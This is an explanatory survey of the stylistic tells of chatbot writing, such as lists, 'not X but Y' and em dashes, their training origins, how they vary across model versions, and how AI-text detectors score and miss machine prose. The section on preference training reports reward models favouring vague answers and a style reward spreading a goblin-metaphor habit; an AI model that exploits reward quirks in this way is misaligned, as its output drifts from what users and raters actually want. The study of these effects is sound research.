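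This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real chatbot. The 52.4% comes from whole abstracts that differ in many words, the values of β are arbitrary, and real training stops before it reaches the ideal solution. A reward model may also miss or exaggerate such a weak preference.

### Length, lists and familiar wording

Raters prefer lists much more strongly than they prefer particular words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,500 pairs of answers from data that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. With β = 0.05, a preference of 65.5% would multiply the odds of a list by about 370,000, enough to put one in practically every answer. Chatbots use many lists, but not that many, so the formula can't predict actual rates.

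The answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time. They showed the pairs to people, four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%.

The reward models' preferences mostly matched people's on lists, but on jargon and vagueness they went against the human majority in more than half of the cases. For a question about the benefits of exercise, for example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one just says that exercise helps with weight, health and well-being. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could become vaguer even if its raters would have chosen the specific answer. This may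 help explain the empty praise that Wikipedia's editors complain about.

Raters may also rely on appearance because reading two long answers is tiring. According to *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

Familiar wording may have a similar advantage. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to believe statements that are easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour conventional answers, and they call this typicality bias. They treat the reward as the answer's real usefulness plus a bonus for how probable a base model finds it:

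*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log *p*_old(*y*)

If α is 0, there is no bias. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The more probable answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Part of this may be good judgement by the raters, since an answer can be more probable because it is clearer, and ratings of correctness wouldn't reflect clarity.

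Putting this reward into the formula for preference training gives

*p*_new(*y*) ∝ *p*_old(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences between the old probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. The model can still produce the other jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* found that prompts asking for five answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompts did.

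Typicality bias explains well why a chatbot keeps telling the same joke. It can't be the only reason, because OLMo's reasoning version lost most of its variety before preference training began. Typicality bias also doesn't easily explain the overuse of words like "nuanced", which Llama's base version hardly used. A higher exponent makes rare choices rarer, so it would favour "nuanced" only in sentences where that was already the most likely word.

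### OpenAI's goblins

Outsiders usually have to guess which rewards a company used to train its commercial chatbot. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account from inside a company. It explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

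The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that many of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest. Its standing instructions were to use playful language, which would explain some of the difference without any special training.

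OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures increased in answers given with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them. A model uses the same internal numbers to produce all its answers, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to others.

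The habit also got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction bans mentions of such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

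The explanation is convincing because OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the outputs and the training data together. But OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, and it doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether it stopped mentioning goblins. The case shows that a reward for a general style can produce a specific verbal habit, even in conversations where nobody asked for that style. Because the reward applied to only one personality, the case can't show that ordinary raters taught ChatGPT to write "delve".

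### Training on older models' output

Training one model on another's outputs makes it harder to tell which stage a habit comes from. The fine-tuning examples for OLMo's reasoning version came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and those for the chat version came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If GPT-4 had acquired a habit from OpenAI's raters, OLMo could have picked it up from GPT-4's answers before its own preference training began. Fine-tuning would then cause the largest change in OLMo, as Parikh found, even though the habit started in preference training at another company. This is only a possibility, since the studies of OLMo don't trace any phrase back to a GPT-4 answer.

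A habit can also build up over several generations of models. Suppose preference training doubles the odds that a model uses a phrase, and the next model learns to use the phrase at the new rate before its own preference training doubles the odds again. After three rounds the odds are eight times as high, even though no single round had a large effect.

Without a reward that keeps favouring one phrase, variety depends on whether developers keep the human text. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises research on models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. Variety stays stable if developers add the output to the human text, but it shrinks towards zero, however large the model is, if the output replaces the human text each time.

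### Which causes fit which habits

The "not X but Y" pattern probably has several causes. Boggia suggests it comes partly from advertising copy and motivational posts in the pre-training data, where it helps hold readers' attention, but hasn't measured how common it is there. Peng and colleagues followed the Mandarin version of the pattern through the training of five families of open models. It became more common after fine-tuning in all five, and more common again after DPO in the two families with a DPO model available. In two public preference datasets, preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain it than rejected ones.

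Automated evaluators also seem to favour the "not X but Y" pattern. Peng and colleagues took correct but unnecessary uses of it and reordered them as "Y, not X". Three of five reward models scored the original higher in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties, while one favoured the new order. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred answers with the denial to answers without it, equally whether or not the context called for one. An automated judge called the sentence about Messi's World Cup title "slightly odd logically" but still chose it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

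These results are consistent with fine-tuning and preference training both encouraging the pattern, but they can't explain why commercial models use it so much. Ten of the twelve open versions used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, about half the human rate or less, whereas the commercial models used it far more than people did. Something in commercial training must increase its use much further, but outsiders can't see what.

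Raters' preferences are the best-supported cause of lists and long answers, since people chose lists both in real training data and in a controlled comparison. Models learn the Markdown they use for lists during pre-training. Their answers are similar in content for at least two reasons, narrow fine-tuning data and a preference for familiar answers, and both strengthen tendencies the base model already had.

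The evidence on single words is less direct. The words that models overuse are much more common in the tuned versions of Llama than in the base versions, so the cause lies mostly in later training, but the experiment linking these words to raters' preferences is fragile. A later study by Juzek, which Lee describes, compared GPT-4.1's text with human text in 34 languages and found that the model overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of them. The habit could have come from tuning on mostly English data and carried over into other languages, but pre-training on mostly English data could have the same effect.

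The causes of the grammatical habits are the least certain. Reinhart and colleagues showed that participial clauses and nominalizations are more common in the tuned versions of Llama than in the base versions. To find out whether these habits come from the examples or from the raters, researchers would have to count them at each saved stage of training, as Peng and colleagues did for "not X, but Y".

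## How tells differ between models and change over time

Companies train their chatbots on different examples and reward different answers, and they change both from one release to the next. Some of the tells described so far are therefore averages over several models, and others are specific to one model in one year.

### Telling models apart

To find out how different the chatbots are, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to name the model behind an answer. They put the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then removed part of the information from the answers and trained new classifiers on what was left:

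| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| The layout, without the words | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Much of what identifies a model is how often it uses each word, since shuffling the words lowers a classifier's accuracy by only a few points. Even the most common words differ in frequency, with Claude using "the", "and" and "of" less than the other models did. Openings also help identify a model. ChatGPT often opens with "certainly" and Claude with "based on the text", and a classifier given only the first token was right about half the time.

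The results for paraphrases and translations suggest that models also differ in the content of their answers. They don't show that a classifier trained on ordinary answers would work on paraphrased ones, because Sun and colleagues used paraphrases to train the classifiers they tested on paraphrases.

Models with similar training are harder to tell apart. A classifier identified which of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had written a text with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The examples used for fine-tuning seem to matter a lot. When the researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% for guessing. When they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

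In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compares short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT wrote "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the opposite. Rudnicka also used Delta, which measures the distance between texts based on their common words. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was 0.92 from ChatGPT's whole collection and 1.49 from Gemini's. The first distance is somewhat low because the sample came from the collection it was compared with.

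### Naming the company behind a text

By late 2026, a chatbot could do much of this without any special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed other chatbots one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight companies.

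It hardly ever identified the exact model. For models released in 2026, it did so for one text out of 1,792, probably because its training data contained little or no text from the newest models. It usually named an older model from the same company, so part of each company's style must survive from one version to the next.

When asked for their reasons, the three best chatbots at this task gave similar descriptions. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and missing Oxford commas; Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with heavy use of adjectives and clichés, and invented named sources in news articles. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the agreement makes these profiles more believable.

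All three chatbots attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's output, which could explain the resemblance. The chatbots might also guess a famous name when they don't recognise a style. Desai and colleagues think this happens with most open models, but for these two models' texts the chatbots also cited the dry wit they associate with Claude. Under either explanation, the answer "Claude" is less reliable than the 99.8% figure would lead readers to expect.

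### Graphite's count of tells

The largest comparison of successive versions is the analysis of web articles mentioned earlier, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), produced for the digital marketing agency Graphite. It compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 10,000 articles on the same topics from each of nine models. A tell is defined as a word, short phrase or pattern with gaps that is common enough to count and that a model uses at least twice as often as people do. An October update (Graphite, 2026) added Claude Opus 5.5.

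The September study found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of which belonged to only one of the three model families. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did. GPT-6 Astra tended to use phrases such as "not simply", and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to use formal transitions such as "furthermore".

Versions within a family differ too. Of all the tells found in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, 45% appeared in both. The overlap is larger than that figure suggests, because if each model has about the same number of tells, about 62% of each model's tells also appear in the other. The cut-off also exaggerates the differences. If one model uses a phrase at 2.1 times the human rate and the other uses it at 1.9 times, the phrase counts as a tell only of the first.

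The number of tells fell with each Claude Opus version in the study:

| Model | Tells |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3,746 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,059 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,666 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,548 |

The GPT models show no such decline. Astra had around 3,700 tells, slightly more than Sol. The number of tells changed little between the last two Claude versions, but many of the tells themselves changed. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5.

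In *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, Franzen (2026) used one fixed prompt for every model. The prompt didn't ask the models to imitate people or avoid known tells, so the counts describe their default behaviour. Graphite isn't an academic group, but it has published its articles and lists of tells, so other researchers can check the counts.

### The em dash

The long dash, or em dash, is the most famous tell and has changed the most. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5 used it 2.92 times per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used it 0.015 times, or about once in 67,000 words. Astra used it 88% less often than human writers did.

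The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (30 July 2026) found that only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers. ChatGPT used markedly fewer dashes than any other model or human writer in the study. The magazine gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of its own articles and asked them to write new versions. The resulting collection contained 1.2 million words by people and models. The magazine also compared the models' texts with American journalism and extracts from novels.

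The two studies agree about ChatGPT but seem to disagree about Claude, since Druck found that Opus 5 used dashes about as often as people do. Opus 5.5 can't explain the difference, because Anthropic released it on 22 September, almost eight weeks after The Economist's article. The magazine doesn't say which version of Claude it tested, so it may have used an older one.

The human texts also differ, and this may matter just as much. Brewster (2026) counted dashes in 1,276 essays from popular newsletters on Substack, Pew counted them on web pages, and Freeburg counted them in eight human essays. Their rates are far apart:

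| Texts | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Web pages, early 2023 (Pew Research Center) | 0.58 |
| Web pages, early 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 1.12 |
| Substack essays before ChatGPT (Brewster) | about 1 |
| Substack essays, early 2026 (Brewster) | nearly 5 |
| Eight human essays (Freeburg) | 3.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Franzen) | 2.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Franzen) | 0.015 |

Whether a model overuses dashes depends on the writing it is compared with, unless its rate is as extreme as that of Opus 5.5. Opus 5 would look like a heavy user next to Pew's web pages from early 2023, since its rate is five times theirs, but it would look fairly normal next to Freeburg's essays.

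Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has changed in the same way. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The previous version used 6.4 em dashes per reply, while the new one used about one per 20 replies. The new replies were also 43% shorter, but at the old rate, replies of that length would still have had 3.6 dashes each. Fable 5.2 gave its answer earlier and added less detail. Even so, its estimated chance of seeming more natural than the previous version was only 25%.

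### Word-distribution divergence

A model can lose its famous tells and still move further from human writing. Graphite measures this with word-distribution divergence, which compares how often two collections use every single word. A simple version of such a measure is

*D* = ½ Σ |*m*(*w*) − *h*(*w*)|

where *m*(*w*) and *h*(*w*) are the shares of word *w* in the model's text and in the human text. *D* is 0 if the shares are all equal.

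A new model can lose a well-known tell and still be further from human usage than an old one, because it overuses a word that readers wouldn't notice. Suppose people use "delve" 0.01 times per 1,000 words and "not" 5 times. An old model uses "delve" 0.3 times and "not" 5 times, so its gaps from human usage add up to 0.29. A new model uses "delve" as often as people do but "not" 8 times, so its gaps add up to 3, about ten times as much.

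On Graphite's measure of divergence from human writing, recent Claude models have moved closer to human prose and GPT models have moved further away. The divergence fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, but rose from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra is also further from human writing than the older GPT-4.1, even though well-known tells have weakened in all three model families. The Economist concluded in July that AI writing gets closer to human prose with every update. Graphite's figures support this for recent Claude models but not for GPT.

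The measure ignores punctuation and word order, so it misses em dashes and doesn't count phrases such as "rather than" as units. Two collections of human articles also wouldn't score exactly 0, so the figures are better for comparing models than for judging how human any one model sounds.

The models rank differently on another of Graphite's measures. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score a sample of articles for "mannered prose", which uses metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Articles by people scored 6.65, Astra's 7.91, Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Opus 5's 16.75. Astra is closest to people on this measure, although its word choice diverges from theirs about twice as much as Opus 5.5's does. Opus 5 was both the judge and one of the models compared, so these scores are rougher than the word counts.

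### Why famous tells fade

Developers might remove a tell on purpose, or it might disappear as a side effect of other changes in training. It could also become rarer in published text because people delete it or stop using it in their own writing.

Human editing can't explain the low rate of dashes in Graphite's study, since the articles came straight from the models. Models might learn to use fewer dashes from training text by people who avoid them, but this change would probably be gradual and would hardly push the rate so far below the human one.

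A deliberate change by Anthropic seems more likely. The dash nearly disappeared between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while the total number of tells fell by 4% and a set of 11 well-known tells weakened by only 6%. Druck told Franzen that he suspects developers test for particular habits and try to remove them, though he called this a guess. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to avoid em dashes when users asked it to.

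But dash use could have fallen without anyone targeting it directly. Juzek told The Economist that models pick up what people find impressive and drop what they don't. If raters have come to dislike dashes because they sound like a chatbot, preference training could make models use fewer of them. By the formula from the previous section, with β = 0.05, if raters chose the answer without dashes 58% of the time, the share of a model's answers containing dashes could fall from 90% to about 1%.

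The available evidence doesn't show whether dashes dropped in Fable 5.2 because of a rule against them or a change in raters' taste. Anthropic hasn't explained the drop, and to find the cause, outsiders would need to see the rewards and training data, as OpenAI's staff did when they investigated the goblins.

Many other changes are probably unintended. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. It's unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted to remove "in addition". Retraining a model with different data and rewards shifts the probabilities of thousands of phrases, and some become common enough to be tells.

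### People who avoid the tells

Suspicion of the dash has spread well beyond people who study AI. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) describes how social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The post also contained the phrase "This isn't just history", followed by what it was instead, and this pattern may also have made readers suspicious.

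Linguists call the process behind such reactions enregisterment. People see certain features in one kind of source so often that they come to recognise them as a style, which they then imitate, mock or avoid. Linguist in the Wild (2026), in *Sounds Like a Machine*, notes that this can happen even when the features aren't reliable evidence, and admits to policing their own writing. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already Use It*, objects to being told to use fewer dashes, having picked up the habit of using them from a writing manual long before ChatGPT. Miranda argues that dashes point to AI only if the writer didn't already use them.

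Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, tested what happens when people try to write unlike a machine. Each participant edited a news article to make it sound more human than a simulated model's work, then passed the result to the next participant. The simulated model had supposedly learned from all the earlier edits, so an old trick would no longer be enough. In every planned round, participants still found changes that they thought helped.

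In one experiment, participants edited texts to make them seem more human. The vocabulary became steadily less varied, while sentence complexity showed no systematic change. Using a less varied vocabulary could backfire, since several studies have found that people use a wider vocabulary than models. The experiment relied on the participants' own judgement of their edits, so it doesn't show whether anyone else would have found the texts more human.

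Outside the laboratory, there is little sign that people have given up the dash. Its rate on web pages and in Substack essays was still rising in early 2026, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) reports a rise in medical preprints. Some writers may well avoid it, but if so, they leave out fewer dashes than are added by models or by people who have picked up the habit. The next few years may show whether models or people supplied most of the extra dashes. If models did, the rate should fall as writers move to model versions that hardly use dashes.

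### What happens to a fixed word list

A word list made from one generation of models gradually stops working on later ones. The words on Pew's list of typical AI vocabulary, which includes "vibrant" and "boasts", occurred 25.7 times per 10,000 words on web pages in early 2024 and 26.0 times in early 2026, while the rate of em dashes doubled. Someone who relied on the list alone would conclude that AI writing on the web had stopped growing.

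Newer lists can become outdated within weeks. In August 2026, the University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* gave "genuinely" as a sign of AI text and warned that such signs might not last more than a few months. Opus 5.5, which uses "is genuinely" much less often, came out the following month.

Grammatical habits seem to last longer than word choices. The Economist found that the chatbots of 2026 no longer use "delve" but still overuse nominalizations, as Reinhart and colleagues had found with the models of 2024. A word list remains useful for texts from the period it describes. For newer texts, researchers have to rebuild the list from the output of current models, preferably several, since most tells belong to only one model family.

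An outdated tell can become evidence against a newer model. At 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, at least 99% of 500-word articles by Opus 5.5 would contain none, whereas human articles of that length would average roughly 1.5 at the rate in Graphite's sample. A dash in such an article is now evidence that Opus 5.5 didn't write it, though an older model could have.

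## How detectors work and what limits them

Detectors score how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Some base the score on how predictable the words are to a language model, some on counts of style features, and some on patterns that a neural network has learned from examples. Whatever the method, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector flags a text as machine-written.

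### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten texts:

| Writer | Scores |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.65 |
| Model | 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 0.95 |

No threshold separates the two groups completely, because one human text scores higher than two of the model texts. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the detector makes:

| Threshold | Human texts flagged | Model texts missed |
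|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of model texts it misses. A university investigating cheating would want a threshold of 0.70, while a company removing machine-written pages from a dataset might accept 0.25.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen model text scores above a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the model text scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88.

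A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed when a false accusation would do serious harm. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) found that AUROC was often only weakly related to the share of model texts a detector caught at false-positive rates below 1%. Many researchers therefore fix the false-positive rate first. They score human texts that the detector wasn't trained on, set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them, and then measure the share of model texts it catches. The 1% rate applies only to similar writing, so a threshold set on journal abstracts may flag far more than 1% of student essays.

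### Perplexity

Probability-based detectors run the text through a language model and look up the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. For a text of *L* tokens it is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_L*)^(−1/*L*)

The table shows three ways to continue "The committee has not yet", with invented probabilities for the three words and the full stop:

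| Continuation | Probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| reached a decision. | 0.25, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| reached a verdict. | 0.25, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 3.2 |
| reached a banana. | 0.25, 0.8, 0.00001, 0.5 | 31.6 |

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Because chatbots mostly pick probable tokens, the simplest detector flags any text with low perplexity. The original GPTZero, an early commercial detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across the text. Other studies use the word for variation in sentence length. GPTZero has since switched to a neural classifier, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

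Human text can have low perplexity too. The Declaration of Independence appears so often in training data that models can predict nearly every word, and recipes and legal notices are predictable because people write them to a formula. Chatbot text can also have high perplexity if the request was odd. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. When a smaller model scored the answer without the request, the perplexity was higher than that of the average human text.

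Perplexity has also become a poor way to detect text from newer models. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested average log-likelihood, the same measure on another scale, on news text from six models, including GPT-4o. The mean AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. A likely reason is that the scoring model's word probabilities differ from the chatbot's. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, described earlier, ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable to the base version of Llama 2 than human ones were. A word like "nuanced", which chatbots overuse and base models rarely produce, could make a text look more human.

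### DetectGPT

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines how changing a few words affects a text's probability. A model usually produces wording to which it assigns a higher probability than the alternatives, so most small changes lower the probability. People choose words for other reasons, so a change to their text may raise or lower it.

To test a passage, DetectGPT blanks out two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, and has a second model fill the gaps. It does this up to 100 times and then calculates

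*d* = log *p*(original) − average log *p*(rewrites)

If the original has a log probability of −210 and the rewrites average −225, *d* is 15, which suggests a machine. If the figures are −240 and −241, *d* is only 1. Dividing *d* by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities gives the final score. *d* estimates the curvature of the log probability around the text. Model text tends to be near a local maximum, where small changes lower the log probability.

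DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. But it works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and ChatGPT didn't provide them. Scoring 100 rewrites is also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) skips the rewriting and compares the tokens in the text with others that a model could have chosen at the same positions.

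Neither method works well any more. In tests reported in *kNNProxy* (2026), DetectGPT's AUROC was mostly below 0.5, which means it tended to rate the models' texts as more human than the human ones. Fast-DetectGPT did better but averaged only about 0.6.

### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector by Hans and colleagues, tries to allow for odd requests like the one about the capybara. It uses two closely related language models, by default two versions of Falcon-7B. One measures how surprising the text is. The two together measure how surprising a model's own choices would have been at the same points, by averaging one model's surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the other gives them. Hans and colleagues call this second measure cross-perplexity. The score is

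*B* = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Suppose the capybara passage has a log perplexity of 2.4 and a cross-perplexity of 3.0, which is what would be normal in such a strange context. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 0.8. A person's plain description of a kitchen might have a log perplexity of 1.5 where 1.5 is normal, which gives a score of 1. The capybara passage is more surprising overall, but less surprising than is normal for its context. Binoculars flags text that scores below 0.901. GPT-4's actual capybara passage scored 0.73, and human texts average about 1.

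The ratio doesn't work on memorised text. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They point out that the score measures whether a similar language model could easily have produced the text, and a model can easily produce the Constitution. The method also misses much machine text in languages such as Urdu, probably because Falcon writes those languages badly.

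Binoculars has held up better than DetectGPT, at least on some tests. On text that models wrote directly from a prompt, *ARB* (2026) found that Binoculars caught 93.5% and Fast-DetectGPT 91.2%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rewritten text is much harder to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, turn human abstracts into bullet points and then back into abstracts. At the same false-positive rate, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two older public detectors each missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites. The studies used different texts and models, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap. Researchers still use both methods as baselines, and *SPADE* (2026) also ran them with newer scoring models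 from the Llama and Qwen families.

### Counting style features

A feature-based detector reduces a text to a list of numbers, such as the rates of nominalizations and contractions per 1,000 words, and passes them to a simple classifier. In logistic regression, for example, the classifier multiplies each rate by a weight learned from labelled texts, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

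In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured 67 of Biber's features in 467,985 texts by people and 11 models. They trained a random forest of 200 decision trees that vote on each text, which reached an AUROC of 0.98. The most useful feature was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Its average was similar for models and people, but human texts fell in a narrower range, so a very high or very low value could suggest a model.

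Their results also show that a detector can rank texts well but label them badly. The collection had 34 model texts for every human one, and a forest trained on that mix had an F1 score of only 0.21 for human texts. (F1 combines the share of human texts that the forest labels correctly with the share of its "human" labels that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) It had apparently learned to label almost everything as machine-written. Training with four model texts per human text raised the F1 score to 0.67 but hardly changed the AUROC.

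The main advantage of this approach is that a person can check which features raised the score. But the detector misses anything outside its list, and Biber's features don't cover layout or most individual words. The models in this collection are also old, with GPT-4 among the newest.

Short texts are especially hard to classify by the rate of tells, because a tell that is common across many texts is often missing from any one of them. Probability-based detectors are also less reliable on short texts, where a few unusual words can dominate the average. In tests by Hans and colleagues, Binoculars caught a larger share of the model texts as the passages got longer.

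### Neural classifiers

A neural classifier learns from example texts without needing a list of features. Developers often start with a small language model such as RoBERTa and train it on texts labeled "human" or "model" until its scores match the labels. The resulting classifier can use any pattern in the words and their order, including tells nobody has described, but its scores come without an explanation.

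A classifier may also learn to recognise essays instead of model-written text if its human examples are restaurant reviews and its model examples are essays. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram's developers avoid this with matched generation. For every human text in the training set, they have a model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. For a review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the star rating and the number of words. For an essay, they first ask the model for a suitable title and then for an essay with that title. Some mirrors start with the opening of the human text, which pushes the model to imitate that text's style. The developers also remove introductions such as "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the classifier would learn to look only for those.

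Goldsmith-Pinkham illustrates the method with an economics paper about pollution complaints in China. Qwen 3.6 received the title, the section and the first 60 words of a passage, and had to continue it in the same scholarly register. The model's continuation warns in general terms that enforcement could affect other firms. The original text states that 95% of firms in 60% of the cities were in the treatment groups, a detail the model could hardly have produced from its prompt. A classifier trained on such pairs might therefore partly be learning that human texts are more specific, even when the topics match.

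In Pangram's early experiments, adding more pairs at random stopped improving accuracy at around 40,000 examples per kind of text, because most examples were too easy to teach the classifier anything. The developers therefore use hard-negative mining, which looks for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags. They run a first version of the classifier over millions of human texts from 2021 or earlier and collect its false positives. They then generate a mirror for each, add both texts to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving. By the company's own measurements on human texts it had set aside, this cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%.

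Mining can only find mistakes on the kinds of text in the pool. Pangram's pool had 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for mining, even though students have more to lose from a false positive than restaurant reviewers do.

### New models and edited text

Nakajima and Mizuno tested how well neural classifiers detect text from new models. They trained RoBERTa on pairs of human abstracts and model rewrites, and set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%. Classifiers trained and tested on the same model version typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Classifiers trained only on earlier versions from the same company caught a median of 95.4% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026.

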